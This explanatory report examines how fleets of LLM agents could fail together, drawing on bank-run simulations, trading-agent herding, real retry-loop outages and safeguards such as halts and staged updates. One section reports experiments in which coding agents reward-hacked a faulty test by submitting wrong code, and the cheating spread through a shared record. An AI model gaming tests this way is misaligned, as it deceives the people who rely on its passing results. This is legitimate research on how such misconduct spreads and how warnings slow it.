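Suppose 15 depositors each have $10,000 in a bank that holds $30,000 in cash and $140,000 in loans. The bank is sound, with $170,000 in assets to cover $150,000 of deposits, but if it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 60 cents on the dollar. The cash covers three withdrawals. To pay three more, the bank must sell $50,000 of loans for $30,000, which leaves $90,000 of loans for the nine remaining depositors, exactly what they are owed. A seventh withdrawal leaves about $73,000 of loans for eight depositors who are owed $80,000.

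A depositor who expects six or fewer withdrawals can safely leave their money in the bank, but one who expects more should withdraw before the others. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, even if they all judge the bank's loans correctly.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank of this kind with 15 LLM depositors over 12 rounds. The depositors could not communicate and saw only the bank's overall condition from the previous round. The bank would have survived if they had left their money in, but it failed in 77 percent of runs across seven models. With four of the models, it failed every time. In a similar test, where eight lenders chose whether to renew a company's loans, the company defaulted in 83 percent of runs. In a crowdfunding test, where waiting does not destroy anything, only 23 percent of projects failed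 to launch.

The design makes failure more likely because each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew the action at random. A depositor that reports a 5 percent chance in every round has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point in the 12 rounds. A real agent with the same slight doubts might have stayed. Fu and colleagues also ran each combination only five times per model.

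The bank's failure rate fell to 26 percent when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed not to withdraw. Coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank.

Contact between depositors does not always help. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated LLM depositors in a social network and found that more connections made runs more likely and faster. Trouble at one bank also spread more strongly to another, even a healthier one, when the two shared many depositors. Unlike ordinary contacts, the coalition members in the other study could make binding promises.

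### What a live fleet of trading agents did

Evidence from real markets is only beginning to appear. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe 3,505 agents that their own company ran for three weeks in February and March 2026. All used the same Qwen model and traded customers' real money in 12 highly speculative crypto tokens.

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where 0 means they have no tokens in common and 1 means they hold exactly the same ones.

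Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But many such cascades would have occurred by chance, because the fleet took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes.

None of this shows that the agents copied each other. They had the same model, the same kind of instructions and the same small market to choose from, so a common signal could explain the rush on 1 March equally well. In the company's later fleet, the software's display clearly steered many agents toward the same trades. Those agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

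A standard measure of herding among investment funds checks whether the split between buyers and sellers of a share is more lopsided than chance would produce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that no study it reviewed had applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. The measure would not distinguish agents that copy one another from agents that respond to the same signal. An operator could tell the two apart by hiding other agents' trades from a randomly chosen half of the fleet and comparing the two halves.

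### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Copying has also appeared in agents that write software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

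When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have influenced the agents in two ways, by showing them how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid separated these by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 percent to 68 percent, so the apparent permission mattered. But most agents still copied it, which suggests that a working method was often enough. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats,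 and 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

Agents sometimes started cheating without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's common instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, about 6 percent cheated. The cheating then spread through the shared record.

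Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

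That gap probably overstates the effect of copying somewhat. Agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds, when they had also seen more honest code fail. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. The experiments with labels are stronger evidence, because Vaid changed only what the record contained.

Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record, and 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

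All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning two did. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents still cheated after reading one.

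## Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents outside markets

Cheating spread among Vaid's coding agents through a shared record of past work, even though they shared no market price and owed no money to lenders. Most of the market mechanisms need more than a shared record. They can occur among agents that update software or order supplies only if those agents meet each mechanism's conditions.

### What each mechanism needs

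The five conditions that matter are a common input or rule, a shared state that agents' actions change, limited capacity, an obligation to act, and action too fast for humans to react to.

The forced selling of August 2007 and the portfolio insurance of 1987 met all of these conditions except speed. People had days to react, but they were under pressure to sell because of lenders' limits in 2007 and a selling formula in 1987.

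The volume loop of May 2010 needed four of the five conditions. It did not need a common input because it started with one seller.

One supplier's recommendations could move many landlords' rents without any shortage, deadline or hurry. Copying only requires agents to see what others did and have some reason to rely on it. Shared recommendations and copying could therefore occur in almost any fleet, whereas a runaway loop needs something that can run out.

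### Three kinds of fleet

Software-maintenance agents fix bugs, restart failing services and update packages, the ready-made components developers use to build most programs. Purchasing agents order goods for a household or a company. Claims and billing agents work for hospitals seeking payment or for the insurers that decide what to pay.

| Condition | Software maintenance | Purchasing | Claims and billing |
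|---|---|---|---|
| Common input or rule | Yes: the same security warnings | Yes: the same product pages and stock figures | Yes: the same billing codes and rules |
| Shared state that actions change | Yes: server load and shared code | Yes: stock levels and prices | Yes, but slowly: the usual level of claims and denials |
| Limited capacity | Yes: servers and human reviewers | Only for scarce goods | Partly: human reviewers and insurers' budgets |
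| Obligation to act | Often: orders to install security fixes at once | Sometimes: a factory about to run out of parts | Yes: deadlines for filing and paying |
| Speed beyond human reaction | Yes | For orders, though not for deliveries | For single claims, though the wider loop takes months |

These entries describe typical fleets, and an owner can change several entries through the instructions and permissions it gives its agents. Software maintenance is most like the market episodes because it can meet every condition at once.

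Purchasing agents could cause a rush on a product. Suppose 300 factories each use 10 valves a week, and the only supplier makes 3,000 a week and keeps 3,000 in stock. A false report of a shortage leads every factory's agent to order four weeks' supply. The orders come to 12,000 valves, but the supplier can ship only 6,000 that week, so half go unfilled. Agents that check the stock level now see zero, which seems to confirm the report, even though the factories still use only as many valves as the supplier makes. If the supplier raises its price, some agents may wait, so a price increase can calm a rush as well as spread one.

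Ross and colleagues sketch how the problem could look in medical billing. Hospitals' agents try to document and code treatment to earn the highest payment, while insurers' agents try to pay as little as possible. The shared state is the general level of billing relative to the care patients received. If many hospitals' agents learn to link the same diagnosis with a higher payment, they push that level up together. Insurers' agents trained on the resulting claims learn to refuse more of them, and the hospitals' agents then adapt.

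If hospitals' agents push payments up and insurers' agents push them down, an insurer that monitors only its average payment might not notice that individual payments are wrong. Suppose hospitals' agents inflate a $100 claim to $125, and insurers' agents respond by cutting every claim by 20 percent. The inflated claim earns $100, the correct amount, but a clinic that honestly billed $100 receives $80. Ross and colleagues did not test billing, and they call it an open question whether their market results hold in other fields.

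### A false security warning

Suppose agents at many firms read the same false warning that attackers have tampered with a widely used package. Each agent follows its owner's instructions and reinstalls the package from the same server. The server can handle 5,000 requests a minute, but 6,000 new ones arrive. Each failed request leads to two more in the next minute.

| Minute | New requests | Retries | Total demand | Failures |
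|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

As long as demand is above 5,000, the rule is:

demand = new requests + 2 × (the previous minute's demand − 5,000)

Demand more than triples in three minutes, although the number of new requests never changes. The warning is a common signal that starts the rush, and the retries enlarge it by adding to the load on the server, which is a shared state. Neither mechanism requires an agent to know that other agents exist.

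The loop gain depends on whether the server is full. Below 5,000 requests a minute, an extra request succeeds and causes no retries, so the gain is 0. Above 5,000, an extra request leads to two more in the next minute, so the gain is 2. An operator who tested the system at 4,900 requests a minute would see no sign of this feedback.

Whether the rush ends also depends on when the publisher withdraws the warning. If it does so after the second minute and new requests stop, retries bring demand to 6,000 in the third minute and 2,000 in the fourth, and the rush ends. If it withdraws the warning a minute later, retries alone push demand to 14,000, then 18,000, then 26,000. Without new requests, the loop dies out only if demand is still below 10,000.

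Real agents would not double their attempts forever, and many would give up or ask for help. But the overloaded server in the example still completes 5,000 requests a minute, whereas a real overload can reduce useful work to almost nothing. An agent that deletes the old package before fetching the new one also leaves its owner's program broken until a request succeeds.

### Retry loops in real outages

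An outage at Facebook in September 2010 closely resembled the example. An automated system checked the site's settings in a cache, a fast temporary store, and replaced invalid ones with values from a permanent copy (Facebook, 2010). That day staff changed the permanent copy of one setting to a value the software treated as invalid. Every client read the invalid value and tried to replace it by querying the same group of databases, which soon received hundreds of thousands of queries a second. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the cached setting, which led to more queries.

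The loop continued after staff corrected the original setting. To stop it, Facebook had to cut off all traffic to the databases, which meant switching off the site. The outage lasted about two and a half hours.

A more recent case was a outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes at GitHub, a service where developers store and work on code. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), it began when traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale up. StatusCake's *What Broke GitHub on August 17* (2026) adds that the automatic scaling was monitoring a different part of the system from the one that had run out of capacity.

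Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, recovered later in the day than most of GitHub. Programs that use Copilot request a token, a temporary digital pass, from a central service. Because of a bug in the code editor VS Code, one failed request could set off several more, which could then get stuck in a loop. Techzine reports that traffic to the token service rose from the usual 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. According to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026), engineers blocked the requests that were causing retries and then let traffic return gradually.

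The GitHub outage started with real demand rather than a false warning, and ordinary program code produced the retries. It is evidence for the loop but weak evidence of how an LLM agent would behave in the same position. Such an agent might read the error message and wait, or it might look for another copy of the file, which would move the load to another server.

Loops of this kind are not rare. OpenAI (2026) reported that failed logins on 3 February led client programs to retry, and the extra traffic slowed the distribution of new settings. Most regions had recovered by 1:03 p.m. Pacific time, but the last one took until 3:05. In a separate report, OpenAI (2026) said that retries and the way the system stored and routed requests worsened an overload on 20 April and kept the system from recovering smoothly.

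Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, had a similar problem without any customers retrying. In October 2025, a database failure interrupted the regular checks between a management system and the physical servers it controlled, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to re-establish contact with all the servers. There were so many that the attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The system did not regain contact with every server until 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered.

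### Where the market comparison is weak

Most fleets have no equivalent of a margin call. If one company's agent breaks a program by reinstalling a package, a competitor's agent is not forced to respond. Software agents can have obligations, such as a rule to install every security fix within an hour, but the owner sets that rule and can suspend it more easily than a fund can renegotiate a loan.

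AI agents outside markets usually don't share a common price. A fall in a share's price affects everyone who owns the share, whether or not they trade, while server load affects only those who need the server. It is also easier to supply a software package than to find a buyer for shares, because the file can be copied to more servers and downloading it does not use it up.

Agents at different companies also work in different contexts. One firm may never have used the package, another may require a person's approval, and two copies of a model may respond differently by chance. Earlier measurements suggest that errors remain substantially correlated despite such differences, but near a capacity limit even a little variety can be enough to prevent overload. In the example, if one agent in five asked its owner before acting, 4,800 requests would arrive each minute and none would fail. The same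 variety would help little if demand reached 20,000 requests a minute.

In many tasks, one agent's output does not affect another's. Suppose 1,000 agents write letters to their owners' customers and all misstate the same tax rule. This correlated error is serious, and someone has to correct 1,000 letters. But no letter makes the next one worse, so the harm grows in proportion to the number of agents and stops growing when they stop writing. Research on shared errors is a better guide to such a fleet than the flash crash.

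### Where a fleet could do more damage

A trading strategy spreads when managers discover it or decide to copy it, and the strategies of 2007 were used mainly by professional investors. One language model can serve hospitals, shops and software companies at once, and a new version can reach many of them on the same day. Agents that share a model won't all act alike, because a hospital's billing agent and a shop's purchasing agent rarely face the same choice. The risk of herding is therefore greatest among agents that do the same job for thousands of owners.

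A mistake can also spread between systems when one agent has access to several of them. In May 2010 the selling moved from futures to shares because arbitrageurs traded in both markets. An agent with access to a company's email, code and cloud account can carry a mistake into all three without any intermediary. Faults can also travel far through connected services. The AWS outage began with the address of one database and disrupted the launch of new servers, customer call centres and, for a while, the page where customers report problems.

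Prices in the flash crash recovered within the hour, but deleted data do not come back on their own. The AWS outage, for example, began with a deletion. Three independent copies of a program maintained the database's address records. One was running late and replaced the current record with an old one, and another then deleted that record because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, and staff had to repair the record by hand because none of the copies could.

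Nagaraj and Lee prove that better detection and the ability to undo actions cannot keep irreversible harm within a set limit, so only prevention works. Their proof assumes that a review cannot catch the harmful action in time. That is realistic for an agent that is allowed to delete files without approval, but not for one that needs a person to approve each deletion. Backups also make many deletions reversible, provided the agents cannot delete the backups too.

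A feedback loop matters less when the harm is irreversible. The flash crash became severe only because selling triggered more selling. But if 10,000 agents each delete their owner's records after one false warning, the damage is complete even if no deletion triggers another (a loop gain of zero).

### Who would take the place of the slow buyers

In May 2010 buyers returned after a five-second pause because the index contract had become cheap. When a server is overloaded, no one has a similar incentive to relieve the problem, and agents that add to the load are more likely to succeed. In the fourth minute of the example, the server completes 5,000 of 20,000 requests, so a single request has a 25 percent chance of success. An agent that sends two has about a 44 percent chance that at least one succeeds. So each owner would prefer an agent that keeps trying, although all of them would be better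 off if the agents waited.

In the real outages, the operators' engineers filled the role of the slow buyers, mostly by turning demand away. AWS had no established procedure for the collapse of its management system, and its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database had recovered.

GitHub had a comparable problem on 26 August 2026, when a burst of activity overloaded a database. According to the GitHub report, there was no automatic circuit breaker to limit the load, so staff had to set limits by hand, at first slightly too high to protect the database. They restored service in under three hours, which is fast enough for an overload but would be far too slow for a fleet that was deleting files.

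Companies may soon give this job to agents as well. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane that AI agents respond first when a system fails, and that a person step in only if they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about a complicated failure in which the agents keep trying repairs that make things worse. The people who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still working against them.

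Hochstein predicts this but offers no case in which it has happened. The concern is more serious if the repair agents run on the same model as the agents that caused the overload, because they may believe the same false warning. They could also be unavailable when needed. On 25 July 2026, one faulty settings update disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). A company that relied on those models for both its daily work and its repairs could have lost both at once.

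Purchasing has a closer equivalent to the slow buyers, because goods have prices and a customer with enough stock can wait for them to fall. In medical billing, doctors who appeal and staff who review disputed claims are best placed to correct a shared error. They work case by case, so they could take a long time to discover that thousands of agents had made the same mistake.

### Deployed agents that have failed together

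There appears to be no published case in which LLM agents with different owners did serious harm outside a market because they all acted on the same false signal. This is only mildly reassuring, since large fleets that act without approval are new and companies may not publish their failures. Hochstein discusses security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected, but that is a different concern from separate agents being misled by one input.

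Agents have failed together because they shared a supplier. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that for about an hour and a half on 10 February, agents failed partway through their work for roughly half the people using Claude Opus 4.6 through Copilot in VS Code. GitHub had set its request limits for the model too low for demand.

GitHub (2026) reported that about 84 percent of attempts to start a Copilot cloud agent session failed on 9 April. An internal service had exceeded its request limit, and a bug kept it blocked after the limit had reset, so the failures came in repeated waves. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) covers a shorter incident on 5 August, when a protective limit applied more widely than intended and delayed every new job for 52 minutes, though no jobs were lost.

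In all these incidents the agents stopped or waited, which is usually safer than taking the same wrong action. Stopping or waiting is less safe when others depend on the agents, as investors depended on the market makers who withdrew in May 2010.

Agents are also increasing the load on shared systems. GitHub says commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. Agents therefore plausibly contributed to the peak on 17 August, but GitHub has not said how much of that day's traffic came from them.

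The clearest example of separate AI users doing the same thing at the same time comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Researchers have traditionally reported security flaws in the kernel to a private mailing list. The kernel's *Security bugs* guide now warns that several researchers using AI regularly find the same flaw at about the same time, often on the same day. In a May 2026 announcement reproduced in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, project leader Linus Torvalds complained that duplicate reports from people using the same tools had made the list almost unmanageable.

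The researchers had a common input, the kernel's code, and read it with similar tools. The limited capacity was the time of the maintainers, who check reports and repair the code. According to the guide, maintainers sometimes receive so many AI-assisted reports that they have to ignore inaccurate or badly written ones, and so may miss a real flaw. But people chose to send these reports, and many of the flaws were real, so this was not a fleet acting on a false signal. There was also no sign of a feedback loop, since one person's report did not prompt another's.

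The kernel project responded by having people treat flaws found with AI as public. Tom's Hardware notes that researchers could not see what others had already submitted to the private list. Banerjee's remedy for copying was to hide the early diners' choices from later diners. For the kernel, it makes sense to show researchers earlier reports instead, because someone who can see an existing report has no need to send another.

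## Trading halts, staggered action and other safeguards

A trading halt changes when traders can act, while the kernel project changed what researchers could see before they acted. Most halts last longer than the E-mini's pause in May 2010 but work like it, with orders collecting until an auction reopens the market.

A trading halt helps if more buy orders than sell orders arrive during the pause. Suppose programs want to sell 6,000 contracts at once. The order book holds offers to buy 2,000 near the current price, and slower investors would add offers for 500 more each minute. Without a halt, the other 4,000 contracts sell at much lower prices, which may trigger more selling. After a ten-minute halt, there are offers to buy 7,000, enough for the whole sale. But if bad news also brings in sell orders for 500 contracts a minute, the halt ends with 11,000 contracts for sale and offers to buy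 only 7,000, so the shortfall is still 4,000.

Sellers can also use a pause to check whether a strange price is an error, withdraw an order or find cash somewhere else. Five seconds was enough for buyers to return to the E-mini, but an investor who has to arrange a loan needs longer.

### American halts since 2010

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the 1987 crash. The market's fall on 6 May 2010 did not trigger one, because it did not reach the lowest threshold, which was then 10 percent. That June the exchanges began pausing trading in individual large-company shares for five minutes after a 10 percent move. A single mistaken trade could trigger such a pause, so in April 2013 they began replacing the rule with price bands, which block trades outside a range.

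The bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies they are set 5 percent above and below that average, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the cheapest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds because there are too few buyers, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

The exchanges also lowered the market-wide thresholds, which now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

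| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not do so safely while some of those holdings had not opened and trading in the funds kept pausing. One fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly fell more than 40 percent, far more than the shares it held.

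Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses broke the link between markets that should have brought in buyers. Some also interrupted rebounds. The exchanges later changed the auctions that reopen trading in paused shares, so that an auction can wait longer and accept a wider range of prices when buy and sell orders do not match. The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the S&P 500 fell by less than the required 7 percent.

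The index triggered that halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, it fell 7 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. It did not fall 13 percent on any of those days, though it closed about 12 percent down on 16 March. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. The halts also could not reduce the pandemic's damage to companies' profits. The evidence shows at most that trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

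### The rush before a halt

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. In the August 2007 example, fund B had to close $12.8 million of positions. If its lender wants the money today and the market will close after a further fall of half a percent, fund B should sell now, even at a poor price. Other funds in the same position will do the same, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it raises the loop gain just when the rule is supposed to protect the market.

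The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit both thresholds, with only about six minutes of trading between them. On Thursday 7 January it hit both again, and the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect.

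The thresholds were too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day, whereas the American gap is 6 points. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares fell much further in January after the rule had ended, so it cannot explain the whole decline. The speed of the second fall on both days is stronger evidence of a rush to sell before trading stopped.

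Research on other markets is divided. Cho, Russell and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the highest price allowed that day, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lowest. Abad and Pascual, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. The difference could arise because a trader who expects to be locked out for five minutes has much less reason to rush than one who may have to wait until the next day, but two countries are too few to confirm this.

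The effect of halts after trading resumes is equally hard to determine. Lee, Ready and Seguin, in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), compared halts in single shares with similar moments when trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher and volatility 50 to 115 percent higher than in the comparison cases. Many of the halts were for company news, which may have been more important than the news in the comparison cases.

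More recent evidence is more favorable to halts. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, reviewed the subject in *AI and Systemic Risk* (ESRB, 2025). The committee cites a study of European regulatory data by Guillaumie and colleagues (2020) as evidence that halts reduce volatility once they begin. It also cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who argue that volatility rises steeply as prices near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Both can be true, since the prospect of a halt can increase volatility beforehand and the halt itself can then reduce it.

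### What is in force and what regulators suggest

An exchange's trading halt applies to every order, whether a person or a program sent it, so halts already cover LLM traders. EU rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Proposals aimed specifically at AI are at a much earlier stage.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
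| US price bands and market-wide halts | In force |
| Kill switches at EU firms that trade by algorithm | In force |
| A market-wide limit or stop for faulty AI models | The Bank of England is exploring whether it is needed |
| Public-policy goals written into trading agents' objectives | The Bank of England is exploring whether it is possible |
| Wider and more frequent halts | Suggested by the ESRB's scientific committee |
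| Labels on financial products that use AI | Suggested by the ESRB's scientific committee |
| A financial stake for AI providers in the results | Suggested by the ESRB's scientific committee |

In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for simulations that the Bank is developing with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The simulations are meant to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

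A stop aimed only at AI would be harder to run than an ordinary halt. An exchange can see that the price has fallen 7 percent, but it cannot tell from an order whether a language model made the decision, let alone whether the model was faulty. If the stopped agents usually buy after a fall, the stop would remove buyers from the market, as the market makers' own pauses did in 2010.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. He said that if it did see a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank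 of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Speeches* page lists his 11 November speech as *Principals and Agents*.

Later that month the full committee judged that important financial functions still made limited use of agents, and called for stronger safeguards as agents gain authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. About 46 percent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Regulators therefore have some time, although the survey measured how many firms have agents, not how much money those agents control.

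The ESRB's scientific committee thinks existing financial rules are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them. It proposes more frequent trading halts because AI could make markets faster and shocks more widespread. It suggests that authorities may need AI tools to run the halts, and it wants them to consider instability near the threshold and the risk that trading moves abroad. More frequent halts would give traders more thresholds to anticipate, so the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, is a serious objection.

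EU financial stability authorities have little power over AI providers, which, as the ESRB notes, are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. The authorities can set conditions for a bank that uses a model, but they cannot order the model's developer to change it.

### The same safeguards for fleets

| Safeguard | Mechanism it addresses | What it leaves alone | Who could impose it on many firms |
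|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Feedback loops | Overlapping positions, debts and false information | Whoever runs the shared state, such as an exchange or a package server |
| Random delays and staged action | Sudden overload; staging also limits the reach of a bad update | The error itself | Software suppliers, for their own updates |
| Cap on simultaneous actions | Overload and waves of selling | Errors that do harm one at a time | The owner of the shared resource, or a regulator |
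| Different models or sources | Faults in one model or one source | Errors common to all of them, and shared risk rules | Regulators, within the industries they supervise |
| Limits on pooled data | Coordination through a common vendor | Forced selling, and price-matching with public data | Courts and legislatures |
| Correlation tests | Shared errors, if someone acts on the results | Copying and feedback between agents | Regulators and large customers |

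#### Halts

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop the model output of one of the company's jobs within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, 10,000 agents that each delete one record a second would delete 350,000 records, on top of those they had deleted before anyone noticed. The system also has no effect on other operators' agents.

A company that supplies a model could in principle stop many operators' agents at once by cutting off everyone's access, but it couldn't switch off copies that operators had downloaded and were running on their own computers. Cutting off access would also stop agents that were working properly, including those in hospitals. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the group, which includes finance, technology and academic experts, asked whether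 a kill switch might disrupt critical functions. Members also discussed whether agents act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to keep up.

The owner of the shared state is often better placed to impose a pause. A package server, for example, can refuse requests from every agent, whichever model it uses and whoever owns it. But while a trading halt can bring in buyers to offset the selling, a pause on a server accumulates more requests. If a server that can handle 5,000 requests a minute closes for ten minutes while 4,000 arrive each minute, it reopens with 40,000 requests waiting. New requests still use 4,000 of its 5,000 requests per minute of capacity, so clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes, or longer if agents retry. The operator has to let agents back in gradually, as GitHub did after its August outage.

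Halting agents cannot restore data they have already deleted. Nagaraj and Lee extend their argument about irreversible harm to monitoring and intervention while agents are running. In their model, these measures cannot change the probability that a disaster eventually happens. Suppose the harmful action has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once in five years is about 5.8 percent, however good the monitoring. If owners revoke permission to delete data from enough agents to halve the monthly chance, the five-year chance falls to about 3 percent. This again assumes that nobody can stop the action in time.

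#### Random delays and staged action

Suppose 60,000 agents receive a security warning at noon and all try to download a fix from a server that handles 5,000 requests a minute. If they act at once, 55,000 requests fail in the first minute. If each agent waits a random time of up to 20 minutes, about 3,000 requests arrive each minute and the server can handle them. With a 12-minute limit, the average would be 5,000 requests a minute, and random variation would push demand over capacity in about half of the minutes.

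Delays don't protect against a false warning, since all 60,000 agents still act on it. Acting in stages can limit the harm. If 600 agents install the fix first and someone checks the results an hour later, a bad fix harms 1 percent of the fleet. This works only if the fault appears within the hour and the check doesn't rely on a model that treats the same warning as true.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and it has since released such updates in stages. Suppliers can stagger updates without any agreement among their customers, because they control the release.

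Waiting is risky when the warning is true. Breeden notes that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, which makes computers without the fix easier targets. A sensible limit on the delay therefore depends on both how fast attackers work and the server's capacity. In a bank run or a crowded trade, those who act last lose the most, so a voluntary rule would probably fail because owners have a strong reason to remove the delay from their own agents.

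#### Caps on simultaneous actions

A cap works best when it applies to the total. If 100 companies each limit their fleets to 100 requests a minute, they can all obey their own rules and still send 10,000 between them, twice what the server in the example can handle. The server's owner can set one limit for all of them. An exchange could do the same for trades in its own contracts, but a fleet that sold shares, futures and funds on different exchanges could stay under each exchange's limit, so a regulator would have to add up the orders across exchanges.

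Even a well-chosen cap only slows harm that each action causes regardless of how many agents act at once. If 1,000 agents are each about to send a letter with the same wrong tax rule, a cap of 50 letters a minute spreads the mistake over 20 minutes. The delay helps only if someone reads an early letter in time to stop the rest.

#### Different models and information sources

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing the risk floor requires limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Adding providers did not reduce tail selling in Kohli's simulation, but that selling came mainly from shared risk rules rather than a faulty model. Regulators should therefore consider concentration when they are worried about a faulty model, but examine the loss limits themselves when those are the concern.

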